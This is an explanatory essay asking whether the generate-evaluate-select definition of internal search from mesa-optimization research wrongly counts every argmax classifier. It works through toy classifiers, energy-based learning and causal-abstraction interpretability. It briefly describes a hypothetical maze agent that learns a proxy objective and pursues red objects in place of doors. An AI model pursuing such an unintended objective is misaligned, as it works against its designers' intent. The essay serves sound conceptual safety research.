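# Does every argmax classifier count as internal search?

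## The definition of internal search and what a classifier computes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". A training algorithm sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps to reduce a measure of error (the loss) on example data. Training is therefore a kind of search through possible weight settings for one that gives a low loss.

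Some AI safety researchers want to know whether trained neural networks perform internal search. A conventional chess program searches by considering possible moves, estimating where each leads and playing the one with the best estimate. A trained network performs internal search if it does something similar as it runs, even though no programmer wrote the procedure. This matters for safety because a search requires a criterion for what counts as a good result, and no human directly chose that criterion in a trained network.

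By a common definition, a system searches if it produces candidates, scores them and selects by score. An ordinary image classifier seems to qualify, since it computes a score for every class on its list and outputs the class with the highest. A definition that admits every classifier would do little to distinguish systems that search from those that don't.

### The 2019 definition

The standard reference, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), defines an optimizer in terms of search. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of options, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function", and contains an explicit representation of that function. An objective function gives each option a number, higher for better. The options can be plans, strategies, policies (rules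 for what to do in each situation) or simply outputs, and a class label is an output.

Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through settings of the weights for ones with low loss. A planning algorithm is also an optimizer, since it searches through plans. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer. ("Mesa" is their opposite of "meta", so a mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer.) The two can have different objectives. In one of their examples, designers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things, and the training mazes don't distinguish the two. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent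 that learned the second objective may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

### Why the definition concerns internal structure

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by its input-output behaviour. In their example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no algorithm, so it is not an optimizer. A person did the optimizing earlier, by searching through possible designs for one that would hold water.

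The example comes from Filan's post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to the researcher Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against definitions by effect, which say that a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. By that standard, the cap optimises for water in the bottle. Filan admitted that this case is not fully convincing, because one can reply that a cap is more simply described as a rigid object than as an optimiser, so he gave a second one. He would earn no money without a working liver, and it is hard to imagine anything else the liver could do that would raise his bank balance much further, but it still seems wrong to call the liver an optimiser of his bank balance. Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the details of the algorithm, ideally so that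 someone could check a program for optimisation without running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced such a definition.

Hubinger gave a further reason to define search by a network's internals in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts. Two networks can behave identically on all the training data but very differently on new inputs, because one searches for outputs that meet an objective and the other applies many rules of thumb. Predicting which one gradient descent will produce therefore requires asking about internals, for instance how simple each algorithm is and how strongly training favours simple ones. A definition in terms of behaviour doesn't help with that prediction.

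Definitions by behaviour also apply too widely. Hubinger and colleagues define a "behavioral objective" as the objective a system appears to pursue, and say that arguably everything has one, including bricks. For any system, we can write down an objective that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. They call the result "neither interesting nor useful". So they were already worried in 2019 that a definition might apply to everything, and a definition by internal structure was meant to avoid this.

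Hubinger and his coauthors focused on search because they expected it to come with a coherent objective. Hubinger said on AXRP that once a model selects from a large space by some criterion, that criterion "has become an objective of sorts", and one had better like what it is. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) makes the same link more cautiously. To the degree that a system selects its outputs by an internal objective, its behaviour may look like a consistent attempt to push the world in some direction. A footnote explains that the paper's ultimate concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it assumes search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives. The footnote calls this assumption reasonable but adds that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient". Search is thus a structural feature that one might hope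 to find in a network, used as a stand-in for coherent objectives because it plausibly accompanies them. A classifier that turned out to search would fit the assumption poorly, since choosing between "cat" and "dog" is not much of an attempt to push the world in any direction.

Hubinger and colleagues did not mean their definition to include classifiers. Directly after the bottle cap example, they write that image-classifying networks, though training has optimized them for low error, are "not, in general, themselves performing optimization". The words "in general" leave room for an unusual classifier that does run a search internally. Their footnoted example of a network that does optimize is TreeQN, a game-playing agent with a built-in tree search. They clearly exclude ordinary classifiers, but they rely on the comparison with the bottle cap and do not go through what a classifier computes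 to show which part of the definition it fails. The comparison is also loose, because a classifier, unlike a bottle cap, does a good deal of computation.

NicholasKees and janus (2022) share the intuition in *Searching for Search*. They begin with Alex Flint's behavioural definition, in which an optimizing system moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points. An image classifier does something like this when it takes in a huge variety of noisy pictures and narrows each one, layer by layer, to a prediction concentrated on a single class. Yet they write that there seems to be a sense that this is not the sort of optimization people worry about. They see an advantage in the 2019 definition because some algorithms clearly satisfy it, such as the look-ahead methods in game-playing programs, but they also concede that "we don't even know what 'search'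 is".

Hubinger and colleagues were no more confident, granting that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists and that this makes it hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. It would therefore be unfair to reject their sentence on a technicality, as if it were a mathematical definition. But later discussions quote that sentence to define internal search, and its wording may cover cases that Hubinger and colleagues did not intend.

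### Generate, evaluate, select

The definition is easier to test in pieces. According to NicholasKees and janus, familiar search algorithms tend to generate candidate solutions, have some method of evaluating them, and use the evaluations to refine the set of solutions over repeated rounds. A working draft of the same post, *Searching for Search (old)*, has a shorter version, in which a system "explores and evaluates a set of candidates and selects from among them". That reduces to three steps:

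1. Generate: the system produces candidates, the options among which it will choose.
2. Evaluate: a part of the system, the evaluator, gives each candidate a score.
3. Select: the system picks a candidate on the basis of the scores.

"The generate-and-evaluate definition" is a convenient name for the claim that any system which does these three things is searching. In symbols, if $S$ is the set of candidates and $f(s)$ the score of candidate $s$, the system returns

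$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S} f(s).$$

Argmax returns the option with the highest score, while the maximum is the score itself. If a route planner finds three routes across town that take 12, 9 and 14 minutes, and scores each as the negative of its travel time, the maximum is −9 and the argmax is the second route.

The three steps are a slightly generous paraphrase of the 2019 sentence. Hubinger and colleagues wrote of searching "through a search space", which may require more than having a few options available, and they did not use the word "generate". The three steps also replace their requirement that the system explicitly represent its objective with a requirement that the evaluator be inside the system. Repeated refinement is in the published 2022 post but in neither the 2019 sentence nor the three steps. Someone who finds the three steps too permissive can therefore try adding one of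 the missing requirements.

### The last layer of a classifier

A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes the classifier's job as finding a good map from those numbers to a label, say 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. In a deep network, most of the computation happens before the classes are involved. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) splits the network into two parts. All the layers except the last compute a list of numbers $h$, the feature vector, which summarises the picture using features learned in training. The last layer turns $h$ into a label. One run through the whole network, from picture to label, is called a forward pass.

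The last layer holds, for each class $k$, a weight vector $w_k$ of the same length as $h$ and a single number $b_k$, the bias. From these it computes one score per class, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k.$$

The dot means that the network multiplies each feature by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. One can think of $w_k$ as a pattern of features typical of class $k$, and the logit grows as $h$ matches that pattern more closely. The logit for "cat" does not depend on the logit for "dog". With ten classes there are ten such sums, which in practice a computer does as one matrix multiplication. The label is the class with the largest logit, $\arg\max_k z_k$.

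Between the logits and the label there is often one more operation. Logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular, which makes them awkward to read as degrees of confidence. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

*Softmax Regression*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through a case with three classes. The network gives a picture the logits 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.1, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

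Softmax keeps the classes in the same order as their logits, because the exponential function is strictly increasing and softmax divides every exponential by the same positive total. A program that needs only the label can therefore skip softmax and take the argmax of the logits. The probabilities matter in training, where the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For the picture above, the loss is about 0.37 if it shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. Gradient descent then raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others.

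The same is true of classifiers that work on text. A spam filter chooses between two classes. A language model predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) computes a logit for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary and chooses among them.

In the last layer, class $k$ has a higher logit than class $j$ exactly when $(w_k - w_j) \cdot h + (b_k - b_j)$ is positive, meaning that $h$ lies on one side of a flat boundary. These pairwise boundaries divide the space of feature vectors into flat-sided regions, one for each class. Training fixes the regions, and a new picture only determines which one $h$ falls into.

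Papyan and colleagues trained three well-known kinds of image network on seven standard datasets, continuing long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on their training data, and recorded the average feature vector of each class. As training went on, the networks' decisions came closer to the rule of outputting the class whose average is nearest to $h$. Once a network follows this rule, choosing the highest logit gives the same class as choosing the nearest of a fixed set of stored points.

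## How a classifier meets the definition, step by step

The triviality objection to the generate-and-evaluate definition is that if nearly everything generates, evaluates and selects, then learning that a network does so tells us almost nothing about it. The natural example is an argmax classifier, a network that scores a fixed list of classes and outputs the highest-scoring one. No standard text sets out the objection in full, though several writers have come close, mostly while discussing something else. We can complete the argument by working through the arithmetic of a very small classifier.

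### Three classes and two features

Suppose a network labels pictures as cat, dog or fox, and the layers before the last have reduced one picture to a feature vector of two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$. (A real network would use hundreds or thousands.) The last layer has a weight vector for each class and, to keep the arithmetic short, no biases.

| Class | Weight vector | Logit | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
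| cat | (1, 0) | 1×2 + 0×1 = 2 | 0.665 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 0×2 + 1×1 = 1 | 0.245 |
| fox | (1, −2) | 1×2 − 2×1 = 0 | 0.090 |

The network outputs "cat".

To meet the definition, a system first needs candidates. The classifier has three, one for each row of the table. The system must then score each candidate, which the last layer does when it computes 2, 1 and 0. Finally, the system must use the scores to pick a candidate, which argmax does with or without softmax.

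The first step fits least well. Nothing in the forward pass resembles coming up with the idea of a fox, because whoever built the network fixed the list of classes in advance. But ordinary search programs can start from a given list too. If a route planner is given three routes, times each one and returns the fastest, most programmers would call that a tiny brute-force search. The classifier treats its three labels the same way. Someone who thinks a fixed list shouldn't count may be right, but they are adding a requirement to the definition.

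The original 2019 wording from Hubinger and colleagues doesn't obviously exclude the classifier either. It allows labels as options. It also requires the system to represent its objective function explicitly, and the six weights in the table do that about as explicitly as anyone could ask, since together with $h$ they fix the score of every option. An objective can give an option different scores for different pictures, just as a chess program's estimate of a move changes from position to position. The logits also seem to fit the paper's definition of the mesa-objective as "whatever criterion the mesa-optimizer is using to select between different possible outputs".

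The remaining words in the definition, "searching" and "looking for", suggest more activity than three short sums, but they are the words the definition was supposed to explain.

### Scores that come after the answer

A weak version of the objection doesn't need logits at all. Take any system that turns an input $x$ into one of a finite set of outputs, and call the function it computes $f$. Now define a score for each possible output $y$:

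$$g(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = f(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The system always produces the highest-scoring output, so $f(x) = \arg\max_y g(x, y)$. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees fits this description. At 17 degrees, "on" scores 1 and "off" scores 0, so the thermostat turns the heating on. A printed table of train times fits too. So does a system that only ever does one thing, because its only option always has the highest score.

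Hubinger and colleagues used this construction to give bricks and bottle caps a behavioural objective, and a footnote in their paper notes that a bottle cap's behaviour is trivially optimal for such an objective in any situation. For the same reason, the description "it outputs the option with the highest score" is just as trivial if the source of the scores is left unspecified.

The trick also works when the outputs are numbers and there are infinitely many of them. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, describe a very broad way of thinking about prediction. A model gives a number called an energy to every pairing of an input with a possible answer, low when the two go well together, and to predict is to find the answer with the lowest energy. They show that ordinary regression, where a network simply outputs a number, fits the framework. If the network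 computes $G(x)$, let the energy of an answer $y$ be half the squared distance between them:

$$E(y, x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert G(x) - y \rVert^2.$$

Suppose the network forecasts a temperature of 21.5 degrees. Then the answer 20 has an energy of 1.125, and the answer 21.5 has an energy of 0, which is the lowest possible. So the network has "found" the lowest-energy answer among all the real numbers. LeCun and colleagues call this inference problem trivial, and it is, because computing the energies requires $G(x)$, which is already the answer.

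In every case, the weak version derives the scores from the answer, whereas in a search the answer should depend on the scores. The thermostat doesn't store a number 1 next to "on", so someone who wants to fill in its scores must first find out what it does. The generate-and-evaluate definition already rules this out, since it requires a part of the system to do the scoring. The weak version therefore refutes only the view that something is a search whenever its output can be described as an argmax. A definition based on internal structure can exclude both the thermostat and the bottle cap. When Filan raised the thermostat in the AXRP interview, Hubinger called it an edge case, so simple that he hesitated over whether it had even a behavioural objective. He then accepted it as probably a good example of a system that has one without representing any objective internally.

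### Scores that the network really computes

The cat, dog and fox network computes the scores 2, 1 and 0 and stores them in memory before it produces a label, and the label depends on them. Adding a bias of 1.5 to the dog row raises the dog's logit to 2.5, so the network labels the same picture "dog" instead of "cat". The thermostat's scores are imaginary, so nobody can intervene on them in this way.

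This is the strong version of the objection, and looking inside the system doesn't answer it. The classifier contains a row of weights for each option, a score for each option and an operation that picks the largest score, though how much of a deep network's work happens in these last sums is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues excluded the bottle cap because it isn't running any sort of optimization algorithm. The classifier is harder to exclude on that ground, because a simple program for argmax can be described as an optimization algorithm that goes through a list and remembers the best entry so far. It starts with cat at 2, compares it with dog and then fox, keeps cat both times, and stops.

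LeCun and colleagues treat the multiclass classifier this way. The network produces one number per class, which they interpret as the penalty for assigning the input to that class, and inference means choosing the class with the smallest penalty. In the example, the penalties would be −2, −1 and 0. They call inference trivial for regression and for the two-class classifier, but they don't use the word for the multiclass classifier, which has more than two classes and so several numbers to compare.

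Their general formula is the generate-and-evaluate definition with a minus sign:

$$Y^* = \arg\min_{Y \in \mathcal{Y}} E(Y, X).$$

Here $X$ is the input and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible answers. When the set is small, a program can compute the energy of every answer and "pick the smallest". But LeCun and colleagues also list cases where the set may be too large for what they call exhaustive search to be practical. A face recognition system may have tens of thousands of people to choose from. A system that labels a microscope image has to put every pixel into one of five categories so that, for instance, the membrane of each nucleus encircles it. A system that reads handwriting has to consider every English sentence. These problems need a more efficient procedure for finding the minimum. LeCun and colleagues mention several, including A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest path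 through a network of points. NicholasKees and janus give A* as one of their examples of something that most people would agree is search.

The same formula describes both a program that reads off the smallest of three numbers and a program that runs A*. They differ in the procedure for finding the minimum, which LeCun and colleagues treat as separate from the energy function. The three steps of the generate-and-evaluate definition don't specify that procedure. They require only options, scores and a choice, which both programs have.

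The three steps also don't depend on what the options are. LeCun and colleagues group prediction, classification and decision-making together because in each case the model picks the answer that goes best with the input. One of their examples is a robot that avoids obstacles by choosing between "steer left", "steer right" and "go straight". If we relabelled the three rows of the table with those actions and let $h$ summarise a camera image, the same arithmetic would steer the robot left. The arithmetic therefore can't be what makes choosing an action seem closer to having a goal than choosing a label does.

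### The same classifier without a list of options

There is a further problem. Whether a classifier has candidates at all can depend on how someone chooses to write it down.

Drop the fox from the example, so that the network has only to tell cats from dogs. The logits are 2 and 1, and softmax gives cat a probability of

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2-1)}} \approx 0.731.$$

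The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^2$. It contains only the difference between the two logits. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is known as the sigmoid, and in general

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \sigma\big((w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}) \cdot h\big).$$

So we can replace the two weight vectors with their difference, $(1, 0) - (0, 1) = (1, -1)$. A single unit with those weights computes 1×2 − 1×1 = 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.731 again. The program outputs "cat" if the result is above one half and "dog" if it is below. For every possible picture, it gives the same probability as the two-row classifier, but it uses one score and a threshold. It has no separate rows for cats and dogs, and it never compares one option's score with another's.

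*Softmax Regression* derives the sigmoid as the two-class case of softmax, and course notes from the University of Edinburgh make the same point in terms of weights. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two weight vectors, so adding the same vector to both doesn't change it. We can therefore set one class's weights to zero. In the example, cat would get the weights (1, −1) and dog the weights (0, 0). Dog would then score 0 for every picture, and we could equally well say that the network evaluates two options or one.

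Training doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the picture is a cat and the learning rate is 1. Gradient descent raises the cat weights by the remaining error, 1 − 0.731 = 0.269, times $h$, and lowers the dog weights by the same amount. The cat weights become (1.538, 0.269) and the dog weights become (−0.538, 0.731), so the two vectors still add up to (1, 1). *Softmax Regression* sets the general result as an exercise: gradient descent never changes the sum. If both vectors start at zero, each remains the negative of the other throughout training. The dog's score is then the cat's score with its sign flipped, so computing it adds no information. A single sigmoid unit trained on the same features with twice the learning rate would go through the same sequence of predictions.

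One can also make the change in the other direction. LeCun and colleagues start from a two-class classifier that computes a single number $G(X)$, call the two classes +1 and −1, and give class $Y$ the energy $-Y \cdot G(X)$. With $G(X) = 1$ and cat as +1, cat gets an energy of −1 and dog an energy of +1, so cat wins. This gives the classifier two candidates and an evaluator without changing what it computes. They call inference trivial here too, since the winner is always the sign of $G(X)$.

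With three classes, the program needs more than one score and one threshold, but it still doesn't need a list of options. For the weights in the table, two checks give the right label, ignoring ties. The first is whether the second feature is positive. If it is, the label is "cat" when the first feature is larger than the second, and "dog" otherwise. If the second feature is negative, the label is "fox" when the first feature is larger than three times the second, and "dog" otherwise. For $h = (2, 1)$, the program returns "cat" without computing anything about "fox". Rewritten this way, the classifier is a small decision tree, and it resembles the rules of thumb that Hubinger contrasts with search.

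A reasonable reply is that the definition is about algorithms, so we should expect that sometimes only one of two algorithms with the same outputs will meet it. NicholasKees and janus compare a program that has memorised a book of chess openings with a much shorter program that searches through the consequences of moves and, in their hypothetical case, arrives at the same moves. It isn't a flaw in a definition of search that only the second program meets it. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter that a softmax layer meets the definition and an equivalent sigmoid unit doesn't.

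The distinction between search and non-search is useful in the chess case. The opening book has no move to offer once the game leaves its pages, whereas the searching program can carry on, and the searching program also needs much more computation per move. Hubinger had a similar reason for looking inside networks, since he wanted to predict their behaviour on new inputs. But the softmax layer and the sigmoid unit agree on every possible picture, including pictures unlike anything in the training data, and they need almost the same amount of computation. If one of them counts as search and the other doesn't, the label no longer helps predict anything that Hubinger wanted to predict.

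Some changes of notation are harmless. On AXRP, Filan described a badly written maze program with a variable called `my_utility`, which holds the length of a path, and another called `my_maximizer`, which holds a function that minimises. The program finds the shortest path, though its variable names suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger replied that the real objective is the negative of the one named, and that a tool which showed us only the variable names would mislead us. By that standard, maximising logits and minimising penalties are equivalent. But replacing a softmax layer with a sigmoid unit is more than a renaming, because it removes one of the scores. If that change shouldn't affect whether a classifier counts as internal search either, the answer can't depend on whether the program contains a separate score for each option.

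### Remarks that come near the objection

The literature on energy-based learning commonly calls classification a search. *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models* (2005) describes inference as fixing the input, such as an image to classify, and "searching for the configuration of Y" that has the lowest energy. This is weak evidence about goals, because the paper appeared fourteen years before the term "mesa-optimizer" and uses "search" as mathematicians often do, for finding a minimum by any means, including looking at a short list. But it shows that the objection relies on an established use of the word.

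The remark about image classifiers in *Searching for Search* is aimed at Flint's behavioural definition, which a classifier seems to meet by narrowing many pictures down to one class. The small network does this too. It labels as "cat" any feature vector whose first number is larger than its second and whose second is positive, such as (2, 1), (3, 1) or (5, 2). This is easy to confuse with the triviality objection, which is about comparing labels for a single picture. The decision tree shows that a system can narrow down pictures without comparing labels, because it narrows them down exactly as much as the softmax version does and has no scored labels.

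The same post does describe search in a way that is open to the triviality objection. NicholasKees and janus say that, at the highest level, search processes take a large space of possible candidates and shrink it to a single solution that satisfies some criteria. The classifier fits this description except for the word "large". They don't draw that conclusion, but they do say that people disagree about whether evolution and gradient descent count as search, and they take the disagreement as evidence that the concept is confusing.

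A more general scheme from 2022 comes closer still. It splits a decision into proposing options, promoting some of them over others, and acting on the result, and it gives logits over a set of actions as one example of promotion. Its author grants that the degenerate cases cover essentially everything. Even a rock fits, as a system with a single proposal, which is to do what a rock would do. The author therefore separates such one-option "reactions" from proper deliberation, which requires at least two options. The rock is then a reaction, but the classifier is harder to place. The author counts most predictive systems as reactions because they produce a single idea and don't evaluate several, but also says one could argue that a classifier deliberates, since it opts for one category at the last stage. The classifier is therefore a reaction if we look at the label it outputs, but it deliberates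 if we look at the logits just before that. The author doesn't pursue the point, being mainly interested in comparing things like climbing plants and ant colonies.

### What the word would no longer tell us

If the strong version is right and classifiers do search, the inference from search to goals becomes weaker, but no classifier becomes more dangerous. Search was supposed to be a warning sign of what Hubinger and colleagues worried about in particular, a system that takes extreme actions, outside the scope of its intended behaviour, to maximise its objective.

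A positive test for search is evidence that a network pursues goals only if networks with goals test positive more often than networks without them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trained networks pursue goals. A good test might be positive for 90 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. Half of the networks that test positive would then have goals, so a positive result would raise the probability that a network has goals from 10% to 50%. But if the test is positive for anything with a scored list of outputs, and all 1,000 networks have one, then all 1,000 test positive and the probability stays at 10%. The numbers are invented, but a test that every network passes would leave the probability unchanged whatever the numbers were.

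If the objection were right, it would also settle questions that Hubinger and his coauthors regarded as open. They asked under what circumstances trained networks will be optimizers, and the answer would be "whenever they have a layer that scores a list of options". When Filan asked Hubinger on AXRP how often the networks we train are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said that he had no idea and that it was an open research problem, but he guessed that most systems of the time didn't have the right internal structure. Under the generate-and-evaluate definition, there would have been little to guess about, because image classifiers and language models had been scoring lists of classes or tokens for years.

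Hubinger's example of a doubtful case was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a relatively professional level. He guessed that its agents had a lot of heuristics, not much search, and no very coherent internal objective, although their behavior was clearly aimed at winning. Game-playing networks of this general type commonly compute a score for each available action and use the scores to choose one. If that is enough to count as search, then Hubinger's guess was wrong regardless of how the agents played Dota, and one could have refuted it by reading a description of their output layer.

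Counting every argmax classifier as internal search would also make the definition less useful in practice. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to avoid misaligned mesa-optimizers by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising at all. Someone might look for training methods or architectures that make internal search less likely. That project would be hopeless if every network with a softmax layer already counted, and trivial if replacing a cat-and-dog classifier's softmax layer with a sigmoid unit were enough to succeed.

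## Whether the three steps are really present in the network

A defender of the generate-and-evaluate definition can reply that the classifier doesn't really perform the three steps. It multiplies and adds numbers, and "it scores three candidates and picks the best" is only our description of the arithmetic. With enough ingenuity, we could describe almost anything in a similar way. On this view, the triviality objection shows only that people can describe classifiers as searching, which doesn't undermine a definition of what systems actually do.

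Philosophers have long argued about the more general question of when a physical system carries out a computation and when we merely describe it that way.

### Rocks and counterfactuals

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument. The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same microscopic condition twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it, so we can name its conditions during the seven minutes $s_1$ to $s_7$. If A stands for "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B for "$s_2$, $s_4$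 or $s_6$", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall implements the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers replied that the rock matches only one run of the automaton. The automaton's rules also cover states it doesn't enter during that run. For example, if it were in state C, it would move to D. Putnam's labels don't cover such cases. If the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition with no label. According to Chalmers, a system implements a computation only if it would make the right transition from every state in the computation, however it got there.

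This counterfactual requirement is weaker than it looks, as Chalmers himself showed. Suppose a system records all its inputs and also has a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. For any automaton with the same input-output behaviour, we can label each possible record with the state the automaton would be in after those inputs. (The dial supplies spare conditions for states that no input leads to.) All the counterfactuals are then true, so the system implements every such automaton. For example, a machine that always outputs zero would, with a memory and a dial attached, implement a machine that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero whatever the result.

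To avoid this result, Chalmers proposed describing computations as having several parts, each corresponding to a separate physical region that can vary independently of the others. The trick with the labels then works only if every part of the system records the state of every other part. With three parts, such a system triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original size. Chalmers thought a good account should exclude even these impossibly large systems, but he left open how to do so.

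Some philosophers doubt that counterfactuals should matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends the claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton passes through on one run. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, and Chalmers could agree with it, since he says that Putnam's construction reproduces a trace. But a trace is not enough for a definition of internal search, because Hubinger and his coauthors wanted to know what networks would do on inputs the networks have not yet received.

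The mapping in Putnam's argument is also suspicious. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, points out that a list of consecutive integers can "implement" any computation in the same way, with the number N standing for step N. The mapping merely lists the steps, so whoever writes it must already have done the computation, which was also the problem with the thermostat's imaginary scores.

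### The same problem in neural networks

Researchers in interpretability, who try to work out what algorithms trained networks run, can apply Chalmers's requirement because they can set any number inside a network to any value and run the rest of the network from there. Many of them use a framework called causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose as a general account of what it means to implement a computation. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if we can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

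A standard example is a task with two pairs of objects. The network must output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the results. Given two triangles on the left and a star and a moon on the right, it gets "same" and "different" and outputs "no". If we replace the left result with "different" from a run on another input, it outputs "yes". To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on both inputs, copy the part of its state that supposedly holds the left result from the second run into the first, and see whether the output changes to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

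The part that holds the left result is hard to find because networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap some of the coordinates it produces, and then convert the coordinates back into activations. Geiger and colleagues report that in one trained network no sets of neurons matched the variables of the pair-comparing algorithm, but that rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal those variables.

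Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
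3. Every layer has, for each possible output, some state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

This closely resembles Chalmers's example of the machine with a memory. A layer that represents every input differently is in effect a record of the input, and a network that solves the task has the right input-output behaviour. An unrestricted map also defeats Chalmers's remedy, which was to give each part of the computation its own region, because such a map can make each "part" depend on the whole layer. Geiger and colleagues also connect the theorem to the older dispute, and call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument.

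The second assumption is plausible for language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues defend it in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers contain operations that cannot be reversed for arbitrary vectors, but that the models are invertible on real inputs. The assumption is less secure for the last layers of an image classifier, because long training moves the feature vectors of each class towards a single point.

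Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to compare pairs. Rotations worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third. More flexible maps, which were small reversible neural networks, worked almost perfectly in all three layers. These maps even reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for random guessing on a yes-or-no task.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to name Juana as the person Kristi gives it to. The two smallest models never learn to do this, but Sutter and colleagues could still align them with an algorithm that does. With random weights, models of every size aligned perfectly. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. When a network can't do the task, the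 ability must come from the map.

However, the maps did poorly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this kind of generalisation. They accept that, strictly speaking, a network implements every algorithm for which some map exists, since the map would let us control the network. But they deny that every such claim explains much. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that.

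Another response is to allow only simple maps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this is not enough either. They invented a rule that no competent speaker of English follows: singular verbs go with masculine subjects and plural verbs with feminine ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". On a Pythia model, they trained a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation and found a "feature" that seemed to fit the rule. Swapping its value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman shifted the model's preference between "is" and "are". The map had joined two unrelated directions in the model's activations, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

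In their other main example, which is more natural, a Llama model adds two-digit numbers, and a plausible hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. Using a map of the same type, the researchers found such a variable, and swapping its value could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the dimensions were unused, though not quite proof, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful interpretation, but not sufficient.

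### Changing the logits

For the cat, dog and fox classifier, a simple hypothesis is that each class's logit is its score. We can test this by changing the logits one at a time and comparing the label with what an evaluate-and-select algorithm would return.

| Intervention | Cat | Dog | Fox | Predicted label | Actual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 0 | cat | cat |
| raise dog to 1.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 0 | cat | cat |
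| raise dog to 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | dog | dog |
| lower cat to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | dog | dog |
| copy fox from another picture | 2 | 1 | 5 | fox | fox |

The last row is an interchange intervention. A picture with the features (3, −1) has a fox logit of 1×3 − 2×(−1) = 5, and copying that logit into the original run makes the classifier output "fox".

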